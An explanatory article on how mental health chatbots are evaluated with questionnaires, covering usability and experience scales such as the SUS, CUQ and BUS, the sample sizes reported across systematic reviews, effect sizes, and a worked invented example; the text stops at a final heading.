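# Judging mental health chatbots by questionnaire: scales, sample sizes and the limits of self-report

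## What a chatbot questionnaire asks and what its score is used for

A mental health chatbot is a program that converses with people, usually in text, to support their mood, wellbeing or treatment. The idea is about sixty years old. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA picked a keyword from what a person typed and turned it into a prompt, so someone who mentioned their mother was invited to say more about her. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* recounts that people found this comforting, which surprised Weizenbaum. Many later chatbots were also rule-based, using a decision tree to select from replies that designers had written in advance. The best known was Woebot, which led users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour. The Woebot app closed in 2025, which *Toward a Living Meta-Framework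 for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* links to uncertain regulation and a growing preference for newer systems. Those newer systems are LLM-based, meaning that a large language model, trained on vast quantities of text, generates each reply afresh. This makes conversation more natural and personal but less predictable, which is why Olisaeloka, Richardson and Vigo (2026), in *User experience and safety of generative AI-based mental health chatbots*, plan to review safety alongside user experience.

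Researchers who test a mental health chatbot usually ask its users to rate it. They can count messages and read transcripts, but only users can report whether they felt understood, bored or patronised. Sekhon, Cartwright and Francis (2022) point out in *Development of a theory-informed questionnaire to assess the acceptability of healthcare interventions* that people are unlikely to keep up with a treatment they find unacceptable. A questionnaire can detect this problem early. It takes a few minutes and yields a number, but readers can misinterpret what that number means.

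### Five things that often share a name

The narrowest quality these questionnaires measure is usability, meaning how easily and effectively people can use the system. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) compared an LLM-based app with a digital workbook. Among other questions, they asked participants to answer "How easy was it to navigate the app/workbook?" on a seven-point scale.

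User experience is broader than usability and includes whatever a person perceives and feels when using the system, such as trust or irritation. In *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot*, Karkosz, Szymański and colleagues (2024) tested a Polish chatbot called Fido and asked users to rate, as a percentage, how far they had felt understood by it. A user could find the chatbot easy to navigate and still answer 0%.

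Acceptability is a judgement about whether the treatment is appropriate. *Acceptability of healthcare interventions* (Sekhon, Cartwright and Francis, 2017) divides it into seven components: how people feel about the treatment, the effort it takes, its fit with their values, their understanding of how it works, what they must give up for it, whether they expect it to succeed, and their confidence that they can do what it requires. A student may enjoy a chatbot and still think it wrong to confide in a company's software. A single overall question might be "How acceptable is the chatbot to you?" Researchers often infer acceptability from the dropout rate instead. This is a poor substitute, because people also leave studies when they lack motivation, mistrust research or have other events in their lives, and the rate doesn't show which part of the treatment put them off.

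Usage logs record engagement as behaviour, such as how often people open the app, how many minutes they spend in it and how many messages they send. These measures don't depend on people's memory or opinions, but they can be incomplete or inaccurate. In the trial by McFadyen and colleagues, 21 people printed the workbook, so the software could not track their reading of it, and the researchers discarded some very long sessions because the person had probably left the page or the phone open. Some studies have no usable log for each person. Karkosz and colleagues could not link Fido's records to individual questionnaires, so they asked participants how much time they had spent using it, and the usage figure in their results is therefore self-reported.

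A clinical outcome is a change in health. For depression, the usual measure is the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9), nine questions about how often a person has had particular symptoms over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 ("Not at all") to 3 ("Nearly every day"), so the total ranges from 0 to 27, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms.

The PHQ-9 is also a self-report. Jabir, Martinengo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Conversational Agents for Mental Health*, counted 123 measures of clinical outcome across 32 studies, and 120 of them were questionnaires that participants filled in about themselves. The other three used conversation logs or sensors for breathing and skin response. Opinion and outcome questions therefore differ in what they are about, not in whether the answers are subjective. Participants in the app trial were also asked, "How useful did you find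 the app/workbook for your mental health?" To answer that, a person has to judge how they are, how they would have been without the app, and what made the difference. The PHQ-9 requires only the first of these judgements. Researchers work out the rest through the study's design, usually with a comparison group.

Reviewers disagree on how the five concepts fit together. Olisaeloka and colleagues put acceptability, usability and engagement under user experience. *Evaluating Text-based Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (Gong, Wen and colleagues, 2025) puts acceptability and satisfaction under usability. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes user experience part of acceptability and keeps engagement separate. All three schemes are defensible, so "high acceptability" in an abstract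 could mean almost any of these things, and readers can tell which only from the wording of the questions.

Higher ratings for ease of use don't necessarily mean greater improvement in symptoms. In a trial of an app made by Limbic, McFadyen and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, randomly assigned 540 adults in the United States with raised anxiety or depression scores to six weeks with the app or with a workbook that taught the same CBT material. The app group opened the app 9.6 times on average and used it for about 61 minutes, compared with 3.9 times and 16 minutes for the workbook group. They also rated it easier to use and more personal, but ratings of satisfaction and usefulness did not differ significantly between the groups. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 2.67 points in the app group and 2.68 in the workbook group, and anxiety scores also fell at similar rates.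 The trial was large for this field, but it had no untreated group, so some or all of the improvement might have come with time anyway.

Fido's history is similar. An earlier study had found the chatbot pleasant to use. When Karkosz and colleagues then compared it with chapters from a self-help book, among 81 young adults over two weeks, depression and anxiety eased in both groups and the chatbot showed no advantage. (With so few people, a modest advantage could have escaped notice.)

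### Twenty students and a score of 75

In an invented study, twenty students use a mood-support chatbot for two weeks and then fill in two scales. The System Usability Scale (SUS) has ten questions and gives a score from 0 to 100. The second scale measures working alliance, which is the bond between a client and a therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks, with the chatbot in the therapist's place. The students also rate two statements the researchers wrote, "The chatbot was helpful" and "I would use it again", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The mean SUS score is 75, with a standard deviation of 20.

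Each question or statement that a person rates is an item. The answers are supposed to reflect a construct, which is a quality that nobody can observe directly. The SUS's construct is usability, and the second scale's is alliance. Researchers use several items for one construct because an odd word or a bad day may distort a person's answer to any single item.

The SUS is a standardised scale, meaning a published set of questions with fixed wording and scoring that researchers have tested. The two statements about helpfulness and further use are a home-made questionnaire, which has had no such testing. Developing a standardised scale takes much more work. To build their acceptability questionnaire, Sekhon and colleagues collected 138 items from earlier papers, threw out 107, wrote 35 new ones and had judges match the candidates to the seven components, which left 33 items. From these the team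 made two questionnaires of eight items each, and then a general version, which they tried on 20 people who said what they were thinking as they answered. Some of the 20 still had trouble with the items on values, on understanding the treatment and on confidence. The team did all of this before the statistical testing that would normally follow.

That testing assesses reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent a scale's scores are, across its own items or when the same person answers again. Validity is how far the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the intended construct. A home-made item may be reliable and valid, but nobody has tested whether it is.

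Suppose that on "The chatbot was helpful" two students choose 1, one chooses 2, three choose 3, six choose 4 and eight choose 5. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of students, 77 ÷ 20 = 3.85. The median is the middle answer when all twenty are put in order, which is 4. The mean is lower because the two students who chose 1 pull it down, while the median would still be 4 if they had chosen 3. A reader can't tell from either figure that two of the twenty students strongly disagreed, which may be the most important result for a tool meant to help with low mood.

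The standard deviation measures roughly how far a typical answer lies from the mean. It is 1.3 points for these answers and 20 for the SUS, which is large for a scale that stops at 100. If the SUS scores followed a bell curve with a mean of 75 and that spread, about one student in ten would have to score above 100, which is impossible. More probably, most students gave high scores and a few gave very low ones, so the median is above 75. Readers who see only "mean SUS 75" can't tell that a few scores were very low.

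To compare two averages, researchers often divide the difference between them by the standard deviation. The result is an effect size, written d:

d = (mean of group A − mean of group B) ÷ standard deviation

If a second chatbot averaged 65 on the SUS with the same spread, d would be (75 − 65) ÷ 20 = 0.5. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Readers can use d to compare results from different scales. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 147 participants a therapy chatbot, some ChatGPT and some nothing for three weeks. Compared with the group given nothing, the effect on PHQ-9 scores was d = −0.47 for the therapy chatbot and d = −0.44 for ChatGPT. The negative values are improvements because lower PHQ-9 scores are better. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation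 of about 5, as they roughly did in the app trial, −0.47 is a little over two points out of 27.

The meaning of an effect size depends on the comparison behind it. McFadyen and colleagues also report d for the fall in depression within each group from the start of the study to the end, which was 0.65 for the app and 0.59 for the workbook. The two groups' average falls differed by a hundredth of a point, so d for the app compared with the workbook is practically zero, even though 0.65 looks like a respectable treatment effect when taken alone.

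### From the score to the claim

The planned conclusion of the invented study is that "users found it usable and helpful". Many papers make similarly modest claims. Drawing this conclusion from twenty completed forms requires three inferences, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

Researchers have to infer what the chatbot was like to use from the boxes that students ticked on one afternoon. They can do this only if the students understood the items as intended, remembered the whole two weeks and not just the last evening, and answered frankly even if the researcher was also their lecturer. The items must also cover what matters in a conversation, because a chatbot with a clear screen and dull replies might score quite well on questions about ease of use.

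The claim also extends the result from these 20 people to future "users", without giving their number or describing them. Another 20 students from the same campus would have produced a different mean, by an amount that statisticians can estimate. It is harder to estimate how the scores of students who volunteer for a chatbot study would differ from those of, say, a 60-year-old man on a waiting list for therapy. Recruiting more students would make the mean more precise but would not make the sample more representative of people like him.

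The last inference is from experience to benefit. Fourteen of the twenty students in the invented study agreed that the chatbot was "helpful". Some may have meant that it gave sensible advice, others that it was good company, others that they felt less low. The study has no symptom measure and no comparison group, so it cannot separate these meanings or test the last of them. Even a small study can include both. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017), the first randomised trial of Woebot, also lasted two weeks and had only 70 participants, but about half of them received information instead of the chatbot, and the researchers gave both groups the PHQ-9. The trial could therefore report a difference in depression, of about d = 0.44 according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral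 Therapy–Based Chatbots*, and no significant difference in anxiety.

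## How common questionnaires are and how many people answer them

The first Woebot trial was small, with 70 participants, but many later studies of mental health chatbots have been smaller. Several teams have reviewed these studies by searching databases with fixed keywords, excluding studies that don't meet their criteria, and recording how each remaining study measured its results and how many people took part. Each team sets its own criteria, so figures for the same thing can differ considerably between reviews.

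### Almost every study uses a questionnaire

For their 2025 review of text-based chatbots, Gong and colleagues searched three databases in May and June 2024 and kept 132 of the 613 records they found. Researchers used a questionnaire or a standardised scale in 126 of those 132 studies (95%). Interviews were the second most common method, used in 43 studies, at least 37 of which also used a questionnaire or scale.

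The 95% is probably a little high for the whole field. The search returned only papers with a word such as "evaluation", "scale" or "questionnaire" in the title, abstract or keywords, so it could have missed papers that reported only message counts.

About half of the papers (70, including six review articles) used standardised scales. Gong and colleagues followed up the studies cited in those reviews, which brought the total to 81 papers. Across these, they found 109 different scales with documented testing. About half of the scales had ten items or fewer, which makes sense when researchers want people to answer several in one sitting.

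An earlier review by Jabir and colleagues also found little overlap in the instruments that studies used. They searched in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, for experiments that tested a mental health chatbot and reported a health outcome. The 32 studies they found used 203 instruments, including questionnaires, usage logs and sensors. Of these, 150 appeared in only one study (the body of the paper gives 149). Studies gave participants five self-report questionnaires on average, and one gave sixteen.

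An instrument that appears only once may still come from published literature, as most of the clinical measures did (92 of 123). By contrast, researchers wrote 43 of the 54 subjective measures of user experience themselves. If one team asks whether its chatbot was "supportive" and another asks whether its chatbot was "enjoyable", nobody can tell which one users preferred, however many people answered.

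The papers also gave less evidence that their experience measures were valid. Jabir and colleagues found that papers reported or cited such evidence for 83 of the 123 clinical measures but only 12 of the 75 experience measures, which include usage logs. A well-tested scale would count as unsupported if the paper using it neither reported nor cited the evidence.

Researchers who use a tested usability or experience scale usually choose the SUS. Pavão, Bastardo and colleagues (2026), in *Usability and User Experience Assessment of Health Care Conversational Agents*, searched three databases in February 2026 and found 127 studies in which adults rated a health chatbot on a validated scale. The SUS was used in 91 of them. The next most common scale, the User Experience Questionnaire, was used in 15. Six used the Chatbot Usability Questionnaire, the only one of the ten instruments in the review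 that the reviewers considered specifically suited to chatbots. Of the 127 studies, 34 concern mental health, and 21 of those used the SUS, according to the review's lists.

The share of all health chatbot studies that use the SUS must be lower than 72%, because Pavão and colleagues left out studies that relied on home-made questionnaires, and they say there were many. We can't work out how much lower from the review's figures.

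The same review shows that many people had little experience with the chatbot when they rated it. In 84 of the 127 studies, including 23 of the 34 on mental health, researchers collected ratings at a single point in time, in a laboratory, clinic or care home. In the other 43, people used the chatbot for one to 24 weeks. A score from a single supervised session may be a fair guide to whether people can navigate the software, but it can't show whether they would still want to use it weeks later.

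### Most samples are under 100, and many are 30 or fewer

Of the 126 questionnaire studies that Gong and colleagues counted, 87 (69%) had fewer than 100 participants, and only four had more than 1,000. (The paper prints 64.96% instead of 69%; that figure would be right for 89 studies out of 137.) The mean was 533 participants, which makes the typical study look much larger than it was.

Multiplying the mean by the number of studies recovers the total number of participants:

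126 × 532.98 ≈ 67,155 people

A single study, which measured users' bond with a chatbot, supplied 36,070 of these people, more than half. Without it, the mean falls to

(67,155 − 36,070) ÷ 125 ≈ 249

Even a mean of 249 is higher than the number of participants in most of the studies, because three other studies with over 1,000 participants raise it. The 87 studies with fewer than 100 participants had at most 8,613 in total (87 × 99), about 13% of all participants, so the mean depends mostly on the other 39 studies. Since those 87 are more than half of the studies, the median must be below 100, however large the largest study is.

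The published averages are also inconsistent. The mean for all 132 studies is given as 465, which implies about 61,400 participants, but 126 of those studies are reported to have had 67,155. At least one of these figures must be wrong. Without the largest study, the mean would be about 193 using the lower total, or 249 using the higher one. Either way, including that study more than doubles the mean.

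The mean sample size for interview studies is distorted in the same way, on a smaller scale. The 43 studies had a mean of about 80 participants, but 36 of them were smaller than that, because the largest study, with 766, raised the mean.

The studies that Pavão and colleagues collected were smaller still. The 127 studies had 7,040 participants in all, a mean of about 55, but 71 had 30 or fewer, so the median was at most 30. Only 18 had more than 100. The 34 mental health studies were similar in size. By the review's lists, 19 had 30 participants or fewer and seven had more than 100.

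Thirty people can be enough for some purposes. Pavão and colleagues judged that 90 of the 127 studies had enough participants. Only 56 studies had more than 30, so at least 34 of the 90 had 30 or fewer. The reviewers were more critical of the reasons given for sample sizes, which were often inadequate or missing.

*A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support*, a 2026 preprint, gives the best single figure for LLM-based tools, a median of 42 participants per study. Its searches covered June 2017 to July 2025 and found 132 studies, coincidentally the same number as in the review by Gong and colleagues. The median is for the 36 studies in which people took part in tests of a tool meant for clients rather than therapists.

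Fewer people answer the last questionnaire than join the study. Jabir and colleagues calculated that 20 studies lasting more than a day but less than eight weeks lost an average of 19% of their participants, with losses ranging from 0% to 56%. At the average rate, a study that began with 42 people would end with about 34 completed questionnaires.

Researchers can get very large samples from an app's own records without recruiting anyone. *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, 2026) analysed data from 5,082 people who had used the LLM-based chatbot in an app called Mental, including how satisfied they were after sessions. That is about 120 times the median of 42. But all 5,082 were paying subscribers who had chosen to use the chatbot, so the sample leaves out people who had looked at the app and decided against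 it.

### Why the reviews give different figures

The reviewers' rules account for much of the disagreement.

| Review | Search | Studies | What the reviewers included | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabir and colleagues | April 2021 | 32 | Experiments with mental health chatbots that reported a health outcome | Interview-only studies; comparisons of chatbot features; chatbots with a hidden human operator |
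| Gong and colleagues | May–June 2024 | 132 | Peer-reviewed evaluations of text-based mental health chatbots | Studies of patients with severe mental illness, substance use disorders or physical illness |
| Pavão and colleagues | February 2026 | 127 | Adults' ratings of any health chatbot on a validated scale | Home-made questionnaires; tools for clinicians |
| *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support* | June 2017–July 2025 | 132, of which 36 tested client tools with people | Peer-reviewed studies of LLMs that deliver, assist or analyse mental health support | Earlier kinds of chatbot |

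The reviews' different inclusion rules make their figures hard to compare. All 32 studies in the 2021 search measured a clinical outcome, compared with 12 of the 36 in the preprint on LLMs. But Jabir and colleagues had excluded every study without a health outcome, so the gap doesn't show that researchers have largely stopped measuring health. Comparison groups appear in 22 of the 32 older studies and ten of the 36 newer ones, but the older review admitted only experiments (some with a single group), which favours designs with a comparison.

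Testing whether people can use a chatbot takes fewer participants than testing whether it detects or relieves depression. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* covers 18 studies, published between 2021 and 2025, of chatbots that screen for or assess conditions such as depression, with samples of 20 to 3,902 people. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of other reviews, describes a meta-analysis of ten studies on depression and anxiety in adolescents and young adults, with samples of 18 to 1,584. The smallest studies in both groups are as small as any usability test, but the largest are far bigger than most usability tests.

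Reviewers also summarise sample size in different ways, such as "69% under 100", "56% with 30 or fewer" and "a median of 42", which makes their reviews hard to compare. Readers also can't add the reviews' totals together, because the topics and search periods overlap and one study may appear in several reviews.

### Whether LLM-based chatbots have changed the practice

Studies in which people try an LLM-based chatbot usually resemble the older ones. Of the 36 client studies in the preprint, 26 had no control group, and 23 measured user experience, about twice as many as measured clinical outcomes. Only one recruited people with a diagnosed mental disorder, compared with nine of 32 studies in the 2021 search that took place among inpatients or outpatients. The two categories aren't identical, but the gap suggests that researchers have mostly tried LLM-based tools on people at lower risk. That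 would be a sensible precaution with software whose replies are hard to predict, but it means little is known about how the people most in need of help would rate these tools.

Pavão and colleagues' review of health chatbots lists only six studies of LLM-based chatbots, two of them on mental health. Five of the six used the SUS, four had 30 participants or fewer, and none had more than 100. All six collected ratings at a single point in time.

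Olisaeloka and colleagues have since completed their planned review of LLM-based chatbots, and they report its findings on user experience in a preprint, *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Their inclusion rules were unusually broad, allowing any user group or setting, as well as dissertations and papers that only described a design, but the chatbot had to be purpose-built for mental health. They kept 21 studies from 1,899 records. The studies were carried out in 11 countries, and most of the chatbots were at an early stage. Usability, working alliance and satisfaction were moderate to high, but use commonly declined over time. The reviewers call for trials that test whether the chatbots work and that use standardised measures of user experience. Jabir and colleagues made much the same request in 2023.

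More research now involves no users. Only 36 of the 132 LLM studies in the preprint tested a client tool with human participants. Many of the others had different aims, such as helping therapists or analysing text. But LLMs also make it easy to evaluate a chatbot without recruiting anyone, because researchers can send it thousands of written messages and score the replies by computer.

Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, found 20 studies of LLM-based counselling chatbots published between January 2020 and May 2025. Eighteen used automatic language measures. Two common ones, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases a chatbot's reply shares with a reference reply, such as one a counsellor wrote. A third, perplexity, measures how well a model predicts a text. Thirteen studies used qualitative assessment, such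 as scoring replies against a list of criteria. None of the 20 studies reported a registered randomised trial.

Gong and colleagues found some kind of automatic evaluation in 33 papers, about a quarter of their set. The contrast with 18 out of 20 is again partly due to the selection rules, because Cho and colleagues looked for studies that reported how well a system performed and excluded general-purpose assistants. Still, the difference is large, and it fits how computer scientists usually test language models.

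Unlike questionnaires, these automatic scores measure how closely a chatbot's wording matches a counsellor's. A reply can share many words with a counsellor's and still come at the wrong moment, and a kind reply in unexpected words will score badly. The scores avoid some of the weaknesses of self-report, such as faulty memory or the wish to please a researcher, but only because they don't measure the user's reaction.

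Larger studies of LLM-based chatbots have appeared since the preprint's search ended in July 2025. The Limbic trial had 540 participants, nearly 13 times the median of 42, and the trial by Kuta and colleagues, in which one group used ChatGPT, had 147. Adding both to the 36 earlier studies would noticeably raise the mean sample size but barely change the median.

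## How usability and chatbot-experience scales work

Among tested scales, researchers use the System Usability Scale (SUS) most often for health chatbots. John Brooke developed it in the 1980s while running a usability programme at Digital Equipment in Reading, England, where the main product was a menu-driven office system for email, word processing and planning. Brooke recalls in *SUS: A Retrospective* (2013) that customers were often frustrated after laboratory sessions of about half an hour and had no patience for a long form. He needed a questionnaire they would finish and a score that would show managers whether people liked a new version better than the old one.

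*SUS: A quick and dirty usability scale* (Brooke, 1995) describes how the scale's items were chosen. Twenty colleagues, from secretaries to systems programmers, used 50 candidate statements to rate two programs, one known to be very easy to use and the other almost impossible. Brooke kept ten statements that drew extreme answers and correlated closely with one another. Statements chosen this way can separate a very good program from a terrible one, but they may be less good at separating two decent chatbots.

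According to HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), the chapter reported no test of the scale's reliability or validity, though later researchers have found it highly reliable. The scale is also free, and the only condition is that published reports acknowledge the source (Lewis, 2018).

### From ten answers to one score

People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable, so the researcher converts each answer to 0 to 4 points, with 4 the most favourable. For odd items the points are the answer minus 1, and for even items they are 5 minus the answer. The researcher then adds up the points, for a total out of 40, and multiplies by 2.5.

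One of the twenty students in the invented study might answer like this:

| Item | Statement, in short | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would like to use it often | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 2 | Needlessly complex | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 3 | Easy to use | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 4 | Would need technical help | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 5 | Functions fit together well | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 6 | Too inconsistent | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
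| 7 | Most people would learn it fast | 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 8 | Cumbersome | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 9 | Felt confident using it | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 10 | Had to learn a lot first | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

The points add up to 32, and 32 × 2.5 = 80.

If the student had chosen 5 instead of 4 for "easy to use", the score would have been 82.5. A one-point change on any item moves a person's score by 2.5, so only 41 different scores are possible. In a group of twenty, one such change moves the mean by 0.125.

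Brooke alternated favourable and unfavourable statements so that people would have to read each one. Someone who ticks the same box for every statement scores exactly 50 out of 100, whichever box it is, because each pair of statements then adds up to 4 points, and the five pairs give 20 of a possible 40. A score of 50 may therefore come from someone with mixed feelings, someone who didn't read the statements, or someone who couldn't answer, since Brooke's instructions tell people to mark the middle of the scale when they are stuck.

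Alternating positive and negative statements also causes mistakes. Suppose the student in the table overlooks the negative wording and, meaning to praise the chatbot, gives the even items 4, 5, 4, 4 and 4. The student's score falls from 80 to 50, and the mean for the group of twenty falls by 1.5. A researcher who forgets to reverse the scores for the even items would also get 50 from the student's correct answers. Jeff Sauro, founder of the usability research firm MeasuringU, reports in *SUStisfied?* (UXPA Magazine, 2011) that 10% of researchers had made this error. Sauro and Lewis have since tested a version with only positive statements and found little sign of the careless agreement that alternation was supposed to prevent. Brooke concedes he might do things differently if he were starting again. He also accepts "awkward" as a replacement for "cumbersome", which some non-native speakers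 of English don't understand.

Some of the items fit a mental health chatbot poorly. A person who opens the chatbot only on bad nights may strongly disagree with item 1, about frequent use, without having any complaint. If the student in the table had given that answer, their score would have been 7.5 points lower. Item 5 is written for a product with several functions, but many chatbots have little more than a text box. No item covers the conversation, such as whether the chatbot understood what the person wrote or remembered it ten minutes later.

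### What counts as a good SUS score

A SUS score of 70 means that the answers earned 28 of the 40 available points, not that 70% of users were satisfied. To tell whether that is a high score, we need the scores of other products. Sauro collected scores from more than 5,000 users in almost 500 studies of websites, phones, and consumer and business software. The average was 68, which MeasuringU places at the 50th percentile. A product that scores 70 does better than about 56% of the products in this collection. Scores above 79 are in the top 15% and scores below 51 are in the bottom 15%. Low scores are more spread out than high ones, since the cutoff for the bottom group is 17 points below the average and the cutoff for the top group is 11 points above it.

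These percentiles apply to a product's average score, not to one person's score. They also come from studies with roughly ten users each, most of whom rated products quite unlike a therapy app.

In *System Usability Scale Benchmarking for Digital Health Apps*, Hyzy, Bond and colleagues (2022) checked whether the usual SUS benchmark of 68 suits digital health apps. They found 117 SUS scores in 19 papers, one of which tested a mental health chatbot. The mean was 76.64, but 66 of the scores were for physical activity apps, which averaged 83.28. Of those 66 scores, 65 came from a single paper in which two reviewers rated popular apps. Without the physical activity apps, the mean was 68.05, and Hyzy and colleagues concluded that the benchmark suits digital health.

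The match with 68 partly reflects which apps happened to be left. Of the 51 remaining scores, 16 were for first-aid apps, which averaged only 61.29. If we leave those out as well, the mean of the other 35 is

(25 × 71.30 + 8 × 71.06 + 2 × 69.45) ÷ 35 ≈ 71.1

The 25 scores averaging 71.30 come from a "health care" group that includes apps for depression and suicide prevention, so about 71 is probably a closer comparison for a mental health chatbot than 68. The difference is only a little more than one point on one item. It is also uncertain, because each score in the collection came from six raters on average, and some from two or three.

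The largest collection of SUS scores for chatbots is by Pavão and colleagues, who compared text-based, voice-based and embodied health chatbots (embodied chatbots have an animated face or body). The table gives the median score, with the number of studies in brackets.

| Type of chatbot | All studies | Adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-based | 78.7 (58) | 79.5 (51) | 64.1 (6) |
| Voice-based | 69.6 (18) | 72.1 (13) | 59.7 (5) |
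| Embodied | 72.8 (26) | 74.4 (18) | 63.8 (8) |

Text-based chatbots scored significantly higher than the other two types. Older adults took part in a larger share of the voice and embodied studies, which explains a little of the gap, but text still leads by five to seven points among younger adults. People are used to messaging apps, and a written conversation stays on the screen for them to reread. Still, these are separate studies of different products, and very few of them had the same people try two types. (The review is also inconsistent about the extremes, giving a range of 51.4 to 93.8 in one place and 30.1 to 97.0 in another.)

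The age difference is larger. Across all types, the median was 77.5 for adults and 63.6 for older adults, a gap of almost 14 points. The same chatbot could easily score 78 with students and in the sixties with older adults.

The middle half of the text-based scores ran from 73.4 to 83.1, so at least three quarters of these chatbots scored above the general average of 68. That makes "above-average usability" a weak claim for a text-based chatbot. The invented study's mean of 75 is between the 56th and 85th percentiles for products in general, but below the median for text-based health chatbots. If the users had been over 65, the same score would have been well above the median for their age group.

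So many chatbots may score above the benchmark for several reasons, and we can't tell from the scores alone which ones apply. Typing into a box may be easier than using much of the software in Sauro's collection. Hyzy and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers are more likely to publish scores above 68. Test conditions also affect scores. In an analysis of five websites and 224 users, Sauro found that including one difficult task lowered SUS scores by 8% on average, and that repeat visitors gave scores 11% higher than first-time visitors did. A chatbot study with one simple task and a helpful researcher in the room is therefore likely to produce an inflated score.

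Brooke warned against comparing the usability of systems built for different purposes, which he called "comparing apples and oranges", although he thought users' opinions suited such comparisons better than other measures did. The most informative comparison for a chatbot is probably the one he designed the scale for, between two versions of the same product with similar users and tasks.

### Scales made for conversation

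Holmes and colleagues developed the Chatbot Usability Questionnaire (CUQ) because older usability scales leave out much of what happens in a conversation. Its 16 items, half worded favourably and half unfavourably, cover the chatbot's personality, how welcoming it was, whether it explained its purpose, how easy it was to use, whether it understood what people typed, whether its replies were useful and how it handled errors. As with the SUS, each item contributes 0 to 4 points and the total is rescaled to 0–100. The CUQ's maximum total is 64, so one point on one item moves the final score by about 1.6.

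In a later test of the CUQ, 26 people rated three chatbots that the researchers had picked as good, average and poor, then rated them again about two weeks later. The scores separated the three chatbots, and people's second ratings largely agreed with their first. As with the SUS, separating products chosen for being different is easier than ranking three competent ones. The CUQ has no item on privacy, safety or emotional support.

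Developing the BOT Usability Scale (BUS) took more people and more stages. In *The Chatbot Usability Scale*, Borsci, Malizia and colleagues (2021) started with 27 qualities that might matter to users of customer-service chatbots, and asked 29 designers and users to rate the importance of each from 1 to 7. They kept a quality if at least the middle half of its ratings lay between 5 and 7. Focus groups with 16 people then helped turn the list into 42 items. Next, 96 volunteers each tried five of ten chatbots, producing 385 usable questionnaires. After statistical analysis of these, 15 items remained.

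The ability to recognise a safety concern and refer the user to a helpline failed the importance test, with a median rating of 6.5 among designers but only 5 among novices. The ability to respond to the user's mood also failed, with a median of 3 among novices. Excluding both makes sense for a chatbot that handles train bookings, but they may be the two most important qualities on the list for a mental health chatbot.

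*A confirmatory factorial analysis of the Chatbot Usability Scale* (Borsci, Schmettow and colleagues, 2022) then tested the scale in four languages, collecting 1,292 questionnaires from 209 people about 26 chatbots. It recommended dropping four items that fitted the statistical model less well, including items on whether the chatbot could handle an unclear line of conversation and whether the exchange felt like an ongoing conversation. The resulting BUS-11 has two items on finding the chatbot, three on clarity and keeping track of context, four on the information it gives, and one each on privacy and waiting time.

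The items about finding the chatbot make sense for a company website, where it may be hard to spot in a corner of the page, but they mean little for an app that is only a chatbot. The researchers say the scale is untested outside customer service. Anyone copying it should check the answer labels, because the 2022 paper prints the five-point answer scale from disagree to agree in one table and from agree to disagree in another.

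The Conversational Agent Scale for User Experience (CASUX) has 34 items in nine dimensions. Its developers started with 418 candidate items from the literature and interviews, then narrowed them down through a laboratory test and two online surveys. The dimensions include ease of use and robustness, which would suit any software, as well as humanness, etiquette and personality, which apply only to something people talk to. None of the 127 studies that Pavão and colleagues reviewed had used CASUX.

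The most ambitious of these scales, the Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ), covers chatbots, virtual humans and social robots. More than 100 researchers contributed to it over several years (Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues, 2025). An earlier survey by the group found that 81 conference studies used 89 questionnaires, three quarters of which appeared in only one paper. The group therefore set out to cover what researchers in the field already wanted to measure, without tying the questionnaire to any one theory.

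The ASAQ measures 19 constructs, including usability, enjoyability, trust, coherence and the user's alliance with the agent. Three of the constructs are divided into a total of eight dimensions, which with the other 16 constructs makes 24 groups of items. The long version has 90 items, about four per group, and the short version has 24, one per group. People rate each item from −3 (disagree) to 3 (agree). Researchers reverse the sign of the scores on negative items, then average each group separately. The paper also includes estimates of how many participants a study needs, and researchers can compare their results with those of a representative set of agents.

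The questionnaire's breadth makes some items a poor fit for text-only chatbots. Three of the 24 items in the short version concern the agent's appearance, which a chatbot in a message window barely has. The developers also chose not to test whether scores pick up changes in one person over time, and not to cover the results of using an agent, such as better health.

Researchers often use two general scales alongside these. The UMUX-LITE has only two items, on whether a system's capabilities meet the person's requirements and whether it is easy to use. The BUS developers gave it to the same participants as a check, and the two sets of scores correlated fairly closely. The User Experience Questionnaire presents pairs of opposite words, such as "annoying" and "enjoyable", and people mark where the product falls between them. Its scores run from −3 to 3, and 1 or more counts as good. Pavão and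 colleagues collected scores from this questionnaire and a shorter version, all between 0.4 and 1.7.

### A fluent chatbot that gives bad advice

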